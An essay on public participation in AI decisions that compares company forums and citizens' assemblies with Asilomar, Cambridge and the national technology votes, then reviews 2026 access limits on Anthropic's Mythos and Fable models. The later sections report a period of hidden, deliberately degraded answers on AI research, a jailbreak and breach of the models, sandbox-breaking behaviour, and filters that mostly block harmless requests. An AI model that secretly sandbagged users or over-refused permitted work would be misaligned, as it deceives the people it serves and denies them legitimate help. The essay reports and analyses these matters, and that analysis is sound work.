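Chang and colleagues overstate their case when they call the participants highly representative. YouGov recruited them from panels that anyone can join. Of the roughly 16,300 people it interviewed, a third expressed interest in the event and only about 9% took part. The control groups also consisted of people who had expressed interest, so comparing them with the participants can't show how the other two-thirds differed. Pew found ten months later that only a third of American adults had ever used a chatbot, about half the share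 among the American participants before the event. YouGov weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, but this would not fully correct for an unusual interest in AI.

The software that moderates Stanford's discussions may make this problem worse. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation (2025)* found that people were less willing to join a deliberation if they learned that AI would help run it, though this effect was weaker among people who saw more benefits in AI. A sample without the people most suspicious of AI is a poor guide to how much restriction an informed public would want.

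### What AI companies have asked

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and rate principles for an AI model to follow. The exercise became known as *Collective Constitutional AI*, because Anthropic trains its models partly on a written list of principles that it calls a constitution. Anthropic removed duplicates from the participants' principles, slightly reworded the rest and trained a research model on the result. Ovadya and colleagues report that it later used one of the clauses to train a model that it released, so the exercise had a small but identifiable effect on a real product.

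OpenAI's grant programme, *Democratic inputs to AI*, supported outside experiments with public participation. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) describe such a process in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*. They gathered views in large online dialogues, used a ranking method to find points of agreement, and used the language model GPT-4 to help turn these into policy clauses. Experts and members of the public then revised the draft before a final vote.

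OpenAI has since moved towards surveys. By early 2025, it had run pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey in which OpenAI compared the views of more than 1,000 people around the world with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The company reports that participants largely agreed with the document and that it made changes where they did not. Surveys like these reach people in many countries quickly, but participants do not have to answer each other's objections, which is much of what deliberation is meant to add.

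Meta has run the largest programme. After the 2023 poll it held another in October 2024, with 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, participants favoured human-like AI agents that respond to emotional cues and remember earlier conversations, especially if users can control what they remember. (An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks for its user, such as booking a flight.)

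A poll in November 2025 brought together 503 people in the United States and India and six companies: Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. It was advertised as industry-wide, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the companies. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants were comfortable with AI agents doing low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if, for example, the agent had to get the user's approval before finalising an action. Stanford planned a further forum for 2026 with more companies.

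Meta's accounts of how it used the results have become more specific. *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) said only that Meta's teams had been reviewing the 2023 findings to help plan future work. *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* now credits the forum with guiding user notifications and the company's approach to chatbot memory. Participants had supported both, but outsiders can't tell whether Meta would have done the same anyway.

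### Assemblies outside the companies

Organisers that don't sell AI products have asked broader questions, usually of far fewer people. In Ireland, a platform for patient organisations convened a jury of 24 people from September to December 2024 to discuss AI in healthcare. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that the jury called AI a defining opportunity for the country and asked for strong legislation. Many respondents in ordinary polls are likewise hopeful about AI and want stricter rules.

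An assembly in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025 combined a survey of 734 residents with 20 proposals produced by 40 citizens, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). A workshop on AI regulation in Taiwan in December 2024 measured participants' opinions before and after discussion. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that only 30% of them changed their view on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry. Opinions this firm are a reason not to expect deliberation to resolve disagreements about how far to restrain companies.

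Americans have also deliberated on an actual law, Colorado's Consumer AI Act. In October 2025, Stanford gathered 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss it, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. They considered the duties of companies that build or use software to make predictions about people, for example in hiring, housing and healthcare. The law does not cover generative AI, so little of the discussion concerned frontier models.

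Some politicians want a larger process. An Irish parliamentary committee included a citizens' assembly among the 85 recommendations in its first interim report, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*. It recommended one again in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In Scotland, 99 stakeholders, rather than residents chosen by lot, spent a day discussing AI at the University of Edinburgh in spring 2026. The university's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* presents a citizens' assembly as an important next step.

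### How much power participants had

Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels framework ranks processes by how much power the existing decision-maker hands over. They modelled it on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, which describe how much of the driving a human has given up. Applied to the release of a new AI model, the levels would work like this:

| Level | Who would decide whether to release the model |
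|---|---|
| L0 | The company alone |
| L1 | The company, after asking for the public's advice |
| L2 | A public process, unless the company overrules it under criteria fixed in advance |
| L3 | A public process, with no company veto over any feasible decision |
| L4 | As in L3, but the process starts automatically, for example whenever a model passes a certain test |
| L5 | Public institutions that also control when and how such processes take place |

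A higher level is not always better, because a binding process with poorly informed or unrepresentative participants forces the company to carry out a bad decision. The framework therefore also covers the quality of the process, the company's ability to bind itself, and whether the public knows about and accepts the process.

Ovadya and colleagues, two of whom worked at Meta, give Meta's forums an unflattering rating of L1. They say Collective Constitutional AI arguably reached L1 too. OpenAI's 2025 survey seems to belong at the same level, since OpenAI decided what to change. The Irish jury and the Swiss assembly could also only offer advice, because their organisers, a patient platform and a university, have no power over AI law.

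A company can grant more than an advisory role. The Oversight Board makes binding decisions about whether individual posts stay on Meta's platforms, and Ovadya and colleagues count this as L4. But the board's power is narrow, and it was not designed to be representative of the public. Meta gave only an advisory role to the samples it recruited to represent the public on AI.

Participants have had a little more influence over the agenda. In the Taiwanese workshop, organisers chose the main topics from statements on which people had voted online. A transcript published by PDIS, a digital innovation office in Taiwan's government, describes an exercise with OpenAI in which 1,000 American survey participants helped set the agenda of an online forum. In both cases, though, the organisers had already chosen the general subject.

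The company exercises dealt mainly with how a finished product should behave, and none asked participants whether to slow or halt frontier development. Ovadya and colleagues argue that the case for democratic decisions is strongest when a decision affects outsiders who can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the effort. Their examples include the safety standards that increasingly capable models should meet before release. Users who dislike a chatbot's personality can often switch to another, but nobody can opt out of a pandemic. Companies have therefore consulted the public mostly on questions where the case for collective decisions is weaker.

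Deliberative polls can address whether to go ahead with a project or stop it. In 2017, South Korean participants considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation (2026)* reports that, among those who chose a side, 57.0% favoured resuming at the start, 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after a three-day session. The balance of opinion barely moved, so deliberation does not inevitably turn people for or against a risky technology. The researchers also built AI agents from the participants' survey records and had them debate the same question. The agents reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor its later changes, which is a reason not to let a company replace real deliberators with simulated ones.

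A question about frontier AI would be harder to write. The Korean participants knew which two reactors they were discussing, but people deliberating on AI would need to know which training runs a halt covered, how long it would last and whether other countries would join. Otherwise, they might each be voting on a different policy.

### Framing, mandate and cover

An organiser can influence the result of a deliberation by choosing what to ask, even if none of the answers are biased. Democracy Technologies reports that Meta was the first private company to initiate a deliberative poll to collect opinions relevant to its own products. Meta also chose the countries for the 2023 poll. Defenders of the poll usually point out that outside advisers vetted the briefing and participants wrote their own questions for the experts. This addresses the suspicion that Meta manipulated the discussion, but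 not the complaint that it left out important questions. Letting participants choose part of the agenda and publish recommendations on matters the company had not raised would be a better remedy.

Another objection is that voters did not elect these participants and cannot remove them. The executives who would otherwise decide are also unelected, and a good random sample at least resembles the public. That justifies listening to participants, but not necessarily obeying them. A legislature could give an assembly binding power by law, as it does with juries, and voters could later elect representatives to change that law. The assembly that Irish legislators want would be attached to an elected parliament in this way, which also reduces Himmelreich's worry that direct participation duplicates democratic institutions. A binding forum run by an AI company would get its authority only from the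 company.

Small assemblies can also misrepresent public opinion by chance. Suppose that 60% of a country wants to halt a project and an organiser chooses 40 people at random. Even before anyone speaks, there is a 13% chance that supporters of the halt will not be a majority. With 202 people, the size of Stanford's national sample on the Colorado law, the chance is about 0.2%. A small assembly is therefore better suited to working out detailed proposals than to measuring which side has more support.

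A global assembly could include people abroad, whom national assemblies leave out. A report by the campaign group Connected by Data, summarised by The Living Library, sets out five ways to organise citizens' assemblies on AI. In one of them, citizens would review international AI summits and scientific reports.

The suspicion that companies use consultation as cover is harder to dismiss. After the 2025 forum, Cohere's chief AI officer said that the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", namely security, privacy and safeguards. The company and the participants may both have been right about those areas, but a result that confirms what a company was already doing does not require it to change anything. OpenAI's changes to its Model Spec are somewhat better evidence of good faith because they came from points where the public disagreed with the Spec.

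Supporters of consultation can reply that published results limit a company even when they don't bind it, because critics can use them to show that it has ignored its own participants. Stanford and Meta have also promised to report more on how Meta uses the results, hold calls with past participants to explain its response, and support independent researchers who study the data. These steps make it easier to notice when Meta ignores a result, but only a commitment made before the vote would show that the company was willing to accept a result it disliked. In 2023, for example, Meta could have promised to bar its chatbots from secretly using past conversations if most participants opposed the practice. After deliberating, 57% of participants in Brazil, 62% in Germany and 52% in the United States opposed it.

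## How earlier technologies were halted or steered

In 1978 Austria's government let the public vote on whether to switch on a finished nuclear power plant, and committed itself in advance to the result. It lost by about 30,000 votes and left the plant idle. Scientists made other decisions about risky technologies, as did a city council advised by its residents and a government that promised only to listen. These cases are a rough guide to what happens when different people decide, though historians remember them partly because they were unusual.

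### Biologists who paused their own research

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to combine bacterial genes with those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He also planned to put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist telephoned him in 1971 to object, and Berg postponed that step, as Donald Fredrickson recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Fredrickson ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major American funder of medical research, when it issued its rules for such experiments, so he knew the events well but had a stake in how people judged them.

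A pause that began in one laboratory became worldwide in July 1974, when *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) asked all scientists to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or an ability to make toxins that they did not already have. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself and might spread among the bacteria in people's bodies. The eleven signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay worthwhile research. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested the pause, but all observed it.

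About 150 scientists from 13 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. Berg had the final say on whom to invite. Sixteen journalists attended after agreeing to publish nothing until the conference ended. An activist group called Science for the People sent an open letter arguing that such decisions "must not be made without public participation", but the participants never formally discussed it. Lawyers warned the scientists that the public would insist on having a say. Fredrickson writes that this only made them more determined to finish the job themselves.

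On the last morning, the organisers presented a statement they had written overnight. Berg called for a show of hands as the lunch bell rang, and only four or five people voted against. One of them protested that he could not support something without seeing its wording.

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) let most of the research resume. It divided experiments into four levels of risk and set precautions for each. At the lowest level, researchers had to wear laboratory coats and could not eat at the bench. At the highest, they needed air locks, showers and filtered exhaust air. The scientists also planned to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. They ruled out a few experiments for the time being, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous germs. They had very little data on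 the hazards and expected their first estimates of risk to be "difficult and intuitive".

A National Institutes of Health (NIH) committee adopted the provisional statement the next day as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. The NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976) followed in June and covered research that the agency supported. NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978, after a 1977 conference had dismissed the fear that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* would turn into a dangerous germ. None of the feared accidents had happened by the time Fredrickson wrote, some 15 years after Asilomar. He argues that a fair judgement of Asilomar has to ignore this, because nobody there could have known it. He is right, and checking the risks was well worth a delay of about seven months.

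The stronger criticisms concern who made the decision and what they left off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private", as quoted in Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy*. The essay argues that they reduced a broad public question to the risk they understood best, accidental escape from a laboratory. They excluded ethics and biosecurity, and did not consider what would happen when companies deliberately planted modified crops in open fields, which farmers, consumers and environmental groups later fought over. The essay goes too far in saying that the difference between laboratory and industrial scale never came up, since Berg and colleagues restricted large cultures and warned that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems.

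Opinion about the 1975 Asilomar conference is still divided. *Taking responsibility*, a *Science* article for its fiftieth anniversary, argues that self-regulation may have won scientists some freedom in the short run but later produced "reactive distrust". This is hard to test because nobody knows how much the public would have trusted biologists who set themselves no rules. In 2025, the historian Luis Campos told 300 people meeting at Asilomar that the 1975 conference had three competing reputations. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, some people remember it as a model of responsibility, some as needless interference with research, and some as an elitist meeting that shut others out.

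### A review board of residents in Cambridge

Harvard University was planning a special laboratory for recombinant DNA research when a Boston newspaper ran the headline "Biohazards at Harvard" in June 1976. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called public hearings. In a transcript from MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), he told the university's scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room were laypeople. In July the city council voted 5–4 to halt experiments that needed either of the two strictest levels of containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The halt was meant to last three months, but the council extended it twice, to about seven months.

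The council also asked for a board to study the danger. The city manager, James Sullivan, explained his choice of members in a memo for the City of Cambridge (1976). He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral residents because he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a panel of scientists, because scientists disagreed about the danger and he doubted he could find experts who had not taken a side. He instead picked eight residents, including a former mayor, a structural engineer, a nun who worked for a hospital's board, a nurse and an infectious disease doctor. Sullivan named the city's health commissioner as chair, but Dalton's news report on the board's verdict the following January, *DNA, Eventually*, calls the former mayor, Daniel Hayes, its chairman.

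None of the members did scientific research, but several worked in health, so they were probably better prepared than a random group of residents. Sullivan also chose them himself, whereas the organisers of a modern citizens' assembly would draw lots. A less scrupulous official could have chosen people who already agreed with him.

The board could hire consultants and ask Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for reports and laboratory plans. It met twice a week for four months, according to Cambridge Day. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. The board had to decide whether research at the second-strictest level of containment might harm public health within the city. That question did not cover the health of people in neighbouring towns, or some people's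 objection that moving genes between species was wrong even if it was safe.

In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under slightly stricter rules than NIH's. The most important added rule required those laboratories to use specially weakened *E. coli*. In February the council voted unanimously to turn nearly all of the recommendations into the first American law on recombinant DNA research. Even Vellucci supported it. The city's regulations also required safety measures for laboratory workers and put representatives of laboratory technicians on the committees that oversaw the research, according to the National Library of Medicine. A citizens' committee then took over the monitoring, as student reporter Erik Dahl (1977) described in *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals*.

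Scientists on both sides of the dispute praised the board, according to Dalton. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, said the board had "exercised sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, thought the rule on weakened bacteria was stricter than necessary but had no other reservations. The delay affected MIT more than Harvard, whose new laboratories would not have been ready before May anyway.

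The verdict is evidence that laypeople can follow a technical dispute. It is weaker evidence against Brennan's criticism of voters, because board members, unlike ordinary voters, had months to learn, could question witnesses and knew that their own opinion would count.

George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in early recombinant DNA research, thinks people at the time exaggerated the danger but also overlooked part of it. He told The Harvard Crimson that they worried almost entirely about accidents and ignored the possibility that someone would use the technique as a weapon. The scientists at Asilomar had also excluded weapons from their discussion, so involving the public did not correct the mistake.

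Bob Neer, a resident who later helped write local rules for private research, told Cambridge Day that people took the scientists' willingness to stop as an admission of guilt. Baker made a similar complaint about Amodei's warnings. But a laboratory that hid a danger to avoid alarming people would deserve less trust, even if people trusted it more for a while.

### National votes in Austria and Switzerland

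A national vote includes far more people than a review board, but it reduces the issue to a yes or a no.

| Vote | Proposal | Result | Aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, 5 November 1978 | Let a law on nuclear energy take effect so that the Zwentendorf plant could start up | 50.5% against | The plant never operated, and parliament banned nuclear power |
| Switzerland, 7 June 1998 | Ban genetically modified animals, the release of modified organisms, and patents on modified animals and plants | About 67% against | Parliament regulated gene technology by law instead |
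| Switzerland, 27 November 2005 | Keep farming free of genetically modified organisms for five years | About 56% in favour | Parliament has repeatedly extended the ban |

Austria's chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, strongly supported the Zwentendorf nuclear plant. According to the House of Austrian History's *1974–1978*, he first tried to get members of the main opposition party to share responsibility for starting it up. When that failed, he pushed through a referendum. The conservation group Naturschutzbund says the government expected a clear yes.

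The referendum became partly a vote on Kreisky. He hinted that he might resign if he lost, and the opposition party suddenly turned against nuclear power. The result is therefore weaker evidence of Austrians' views on nuclear safety than it seems. It was also so close that about 15,000 people could have reversed it by switching sides. Austria-Forum's *Volksabstimmung* reports a turnout of 64.1%, so fewer than a third of eligible voters rejected the plant.

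Yet parliament voted unanimously on 15 December 1978 to ban nuclear power, so even politicians who had wanted the plant accepted the voters' right to stop it. But Kreisky and the next government kept exploring ways to start it. hdgö says that only the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 ended these plans, but the Zwentendorf plant's own website reports that its owners had already agreed in March 1985 to liquidate the company. The plant cost 14 billion schillings in all, or about €1 billion, and never produced any nuclear electricity. People in neighbouring countries had no vote on the plant, although a serious accident could have harmed them too.

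In Switzerland, citizens who collect 100,000 signatures can force a national vote on changing the constitution. The government, parliament and much of the scientific community opposed two such proposals on gene technology. Voters rejected the first by two to one in 1998 but approved the second in 2005, which suggests that the public doesn't simply fear whatever scientists favour.

Voters stood to lose much more from the first proposal, which threatened medical research and an important pharmaceutical industry and had no end date. The second was temporary, left research alone and took away crops that most shoppers did not miss. Voters seem to have weighed these differences, though opinion could also have changed in the seven years between the votes. The results also fit the polls in which Americans want AI to slow down but hope it will cure diseases. A proposal to halt AI might do much better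 if it exempted medical research.

### Britain's "GM Nation?" debate

Britain's government gave the public a much weaker role when it was deciding whether farmers could grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. It had reason to worry about public trust after failures such as its handling of mad cow disease, as *The origins of the debate* explains. It therefore sponsored a national debate, "GM Nation?", held in the summer of 2003. According to *On evaluating the GM Nation?* (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006), the government promised to consider laypeople's views alongside those of its expert advisers, but did not promise to follow them.

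Participants in the debate were overwhelmingly against genetically modified crops. The organisers' report, covered in FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003), concluded that the public would prefer to wait for more trials, firm regulation and proof that the crops would benefit society as well as producers. It also found widespread mistrust of the government and multinational companies. Many participants suspected that ministers had already decided and that the debate was "only a camouflage".

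Critics questioned whether the participants represented the country, because anyone could attend the meetings or send in a form. According to *GM crops?*, a press report reposted by Açık Radyo, an industry body claimed that campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80% of the forms. The debate's chairman, Malcolm Grant, rejected this.

The organisers had tried to anticipate the problem by recruiting separate discussion groups. They first called these a control group and said it showed that the wider public was not "a completely different audience" from the activists. When critics challenged this claim, the organisers played it down and stressed how opinions in the groups had changed over time, according to The Open University.

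FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) says independent evaluators concluded that the open debate had overestimated how strongly the British opposed GM crops. The polling company MORI interviewed a representative sample of 1,363 people soon after the debate ended. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 85% thought too little was known about the long-term effects on health, but 45% also expected benefits for consumers and 56% expected benefits for developing countries. The debate therefore reflected most people's wariness but understated how many also expected benefits.

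The official aim of the debate, quoted in Gaskell's *Science policy and society* (2004), was to tell the government about opinion "particularly at the grass roots level". A random sample would have served that aim better. Open meetings are still useful for finding out which arguments people care about, but the balance of opinion among those who attend is not a reliable measure of public opinion.

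The government approved one variety of GM maize in March 2004, with conditions, but the manufacturer withdrew it within weeks, so neither the debate nor the ministers' decision determined what British farmers planted that year. A 2023 law has since relaxed the rules in England for some gene-edited plants. According to the campaign site GMWatch, the evaluators wrote that the government's actions and statements around the time of the debate could have undermined its credibility. This might partly explain why so many people expected ministers to ignore them.

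### Where the right to decide came from

Asilomar and Cambridge are useful to compare because they produced almost the same rules. The scientists at Asilomar had the technical knowledge, but their own careers depended on the research they were judging, and no electorate had given them the job. The Cambridge board knew much less at the start, but it advised an elected council that could reject its advice and that residents could vote out.

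The board contributed mainly to input legitimacy, the kind that comes from who takes part in a decision. Its practical results were little more than a delay and the use of a weaker strain of bacteria. Scientists estimated the danger, and people who lived near the laboratories helped to decide whether it was acceptable. This division of labour is close to the one implied by Robert Dahl's argument about nuclear weapons. It worked under easy conditions, however, because the board reached a conclusion that the scientists could accept. If it had recommended a ban, some of them might have moved their research to another town.

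The Cambridge board won much more confidence than "GM Nation?", although both were only advisory. One likely reason is that Cambridge halted the research while the board deliberated, so witnesses and residents could see that the decision was still open. In Britain, many participants thought the decision had already been made, and the government had done nothing comparable to prove them wrong. A company that consults the public about a new AI model while still training it invites the same suspicion.

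Who chose the question mattered in every case. Berg's committee asked how to prevent accidents, Sullivan asked about public health within one city, and Kreisky's government asked about a plant it had already built. Swiss campaigners wrote their own questions and needed only signatures to put them to a national vote. That gave them much more power than any participant has had in an AI company's public forum. Campaigners can also write proposals badly, but voters can reject those, as they did in 1998.

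None of these procedures guaranteed a good result. The technocratic process in the United States produced workable safety rules in 1975, but they didn't address bioterrorism. Austria's vote left the country with an expensive nuclear plant that never operated, and whether that was a mistake depends on how one weighs the cost against a small chance of disaster. But the Austrian decision had a better claim to bind people who disagreed with it, because they had been able to vote on it.

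### How far the comparison with AI holds

Frontier AI resembles genetic engineering in 1974 in that few people are involved. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist, told Michigan Public (2025) that only "a very tiny number of people" did genetic engineering then, so they could keep it more or less under control. The tools have since become cheap and common, and he finds it hard to imagine another meeting like Asilomar. Only a handful of companies can afford to train a frontier model today, so few would have to agree to a pause. If training becomes cheaper, as genetic engineering did, the same agreement would cover less and less of the danger.

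AI companies would lose far more from a pause than the biologists did. Recombinant DNA had no practical applications in 1975, so the pause didn't deprive customers of products or investors of returns. AI companies sell products that people already use, and spend billions of dollars in the hope of selling better ones. They therefore have stronger reasons to refuse a pause or end it early. A country can write off a huge investment, as Austria did with the Zwentendorf nuclear plant, but voters made that decision rather than the plant's owners.

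Secrecy is an even larger difference. Fredrickson points out that scientists earn credit by publishing their discoveries before anyone else. A biologist who broke the moratorium would have had to hide the results, and so would have lost most of the benefit of breaking it. An AI company can profit from a model without explaining how it made the model, and can use it internally without telling anyone it exists. Outsiders can see a data centre but not what it is computing. A pause in AI would therefore need inspectors, whereas the biologists could largely rely on one another's word.

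International rivalry was also a greater problem in the 1970s than Asilomar's reputation suggests. The Soviet delegation told the conference that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. Defectors later revealed that the Soviet Union had been using genetic engineering in a secret biological weapons programme. The moratorium held among scientists who published their work but could not restrain a government working in secret. An AI pause between the United States and China would face this difficulty from the start, because both governments already see the technology as a source of power.

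Whether a decision can be reversed depends on its timing. Austria voted before the reactor had started, and for several years the government could still have changed course. An AI company can also change course if it delays training a model or keeps a trained model private. Once it publishes the weights, it can't recall them, just as no one could recall a bacterium that survives in the wild. The best time for a public decision about AI is therefore before release, or before training if the model might be dangerous even inside the laboratory. Cambridge and Austria both decided before the risky step, but they had seven months and several years to do it. A company can train and release a new model faster than most legislatures can pass a law.

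The biologists could end their pause quickly because they found a simple technical safeguard. On the second day at Asilomar, Sydney Brenner led a session on designing microbes that could not survive outside the laboratory, and by the next morning a group of scientists had sketched a safer virus for carrying genes. The companies that paused AI work in 2026 were also trying to gain time for better safeguards, but nobody has found an equivalent of the weakened bacterium that works for every model. The bacterium protected people only against accidents and could not stop a skilled person from deliberately making a dangerous germ. AI companies that fear deliberate misuse have mostly tried to control who can use their models.

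## Access restrictions on AI models from 2019 to 2026

OpenAI made access restrictions famous in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but published only a much smaller version. It feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. OpenAI released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The company made these decisions itself. Some outsiders built their own version of the full model instead of waiting for its release.

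The original fears about GPT-2 look exaggerated, and critics of later restrictions often cite them as a false alarm, but the GPT-2 case is weak evidence about models with quite different abilities. Most of the restrictions below concerned Anthropic's Mythos models, which are unusually good at hacking, and Fable, the public version of the same models with stronger filters.

| Restriction in 2026 | Who decided | Who lost what | Way to get access | How it ended |
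|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, from April | Anthropic, with growing government involvement | Everyone except about 200 organisations lost the whole model | Selection by Anthropic | Filtered public version in June |
| Filters on Fable 5, from 9 June | Anthropic | The public lost the best model's help with hacking, biology and chemistry | Partnership, and later an application | Narrower filters, still in force in November |
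| Hidden limits on AI research, from 9 June | Anthropic | Some developers of language models got deliberately worse answers | None, since users could not see the limits | Visible limits after about two days |
| Export controls, 12–30 June | US Commerce Department | Foreign nationals, and in practice everyone, lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Government approval | Controls lifted after Anthropic added a filter |

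### Mythos Preview and its chosen partners

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to 12 American technology and finance companies whose systems control critical infrastructure. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them find and fix flaws in their own software before hackers found them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how Anthropic then expanded access. It added about 40 software companies in consultation with US security agencies. The government then approved Anthropic's list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 others. These additions bring the total to about 213, close to the "roughly 200" reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026).

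The stated reason for restricting access was credible, since Mythos Preview had identified thousands of software vulnerabilities. It also made sense to start with companies whose code runs on millions of computers. But one of the first partners was Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, although its importance to the internet is enough to explain its inclusion. A hospital or a small software project might have needed the model just as much but had no systematic way to apply.

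The government gradually gained a say over who was on the list. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that officials had asked the company to cut off a global telecommunications firm, and it quickly did. Other reports identified the firm as SK Telecom, a South Korean company that officials suspected of ties to China. SK Telecom said there was no basis for linking it to China. Such an organisation could publicly deny the suspicion, but it had no obvious body to hear its case.

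Although the partners were carefully selected, outsiders also gained access to Mythos without permission in April, using information from a data breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). This supports Howard's view that leaks are hard to avoid, though temporary access for a few people is far less serious than the theft of a model's weights.

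### A filtered version for everyone else

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it considered no existing safeguards strong enough for a public release. It released a public version less than three months later, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out. Anthropic said this was because it had built better safeguards in the meantime.

The most important of these safeguards are *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by collecting its answers. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but without the hacking filters, at the same price per word as the public version.

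Anthropic published some evidence for both the danger and the safeguards in its launch post. In one test, Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect a harmless virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy better than models built for studying proteins did. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, although Anthropic noted that the test covered the simplest trait to predict. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way around the safeguards and found none, but the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made some progress towards one in a short trial.

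These tests show that the model is capable and that its filters are hard to defeat, but they do not measure how many people would have misused an unfiltered version. Anthropic's post does not include a count of attacks that the filters stopped, which would be difficult to produce because a blocked request may come from a criminal, a student or a security engineer.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including many about symptoms and laboratory results, because the same question could come from someone working on a medicine or a poison. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. The company could have delayed the release by weeks or months to make the filter more precise. Releasing the model earlier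 gave programmers and office workers a better model sooner and let Anthropic earn money from them sooner, but biologists had to keep using the old one.

OpenAI similarly limited GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Two rivals' use of tiered access suggests that the practice does not come from one company's peculiar opinion of the public, although a shared commercial interest could explain it as easily as a shared fear.

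### How often the filters stop harmless requests

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards activated in less than 5% of sessions. This figure includes both correct and mistaken activations, so calculating the rate of wrongful refusals would require someone to judge how many of the blocked requests were harmless. Most of them probably were. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 sessions contain a harmful request, and that the safeguards activate in 4,000 sessions, including all 100 harmful ones. Then 3,900 of the 4,000 activations, or 97.5%, would interrupt harmless sessions.

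Many of those interruptions would be deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably innocent requests that the classifiers block so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Interruptions would also vary widely around the average, because a virologist would trigger the filter throughout the day while a novelist might never trigger it.

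In August, Anthropic reported about 85% fewer interruptions to biology questions. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity filters for people using the company's coding tool. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in early testing, Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1.

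If these reductions compound, cybersecurity interruptions have fallen to about 16% of their earlier level and biology interruptions to about 9%. These figures are rough because Anthropic measured the changes on different products. Some of the fall in cybersecurity interruptions also came from a rule change, because Anthropic let the public use Fable 5.1 to search for software vulnerabilities, which it had blocked with Fable 5.

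Percentage reductions do not show how many harmless requests the filters still block. Pravin Kaushal, an Indian entrepreneur writing in The Wire, wants India's government to buy only from companies that publish this error rate and let others audit it. He argues that a safeguard with an unknown error rate "is not a safeguard but a claim". Auditors could draw a random sample of blocked requests and have biologists and security experts classify them. The experts would often disagree about ambiguous requests, but even rough results would show whether the filters mostly blocked ambiguous research or schoolchildren's questions about mitochondria, one of Kaushal's examples.

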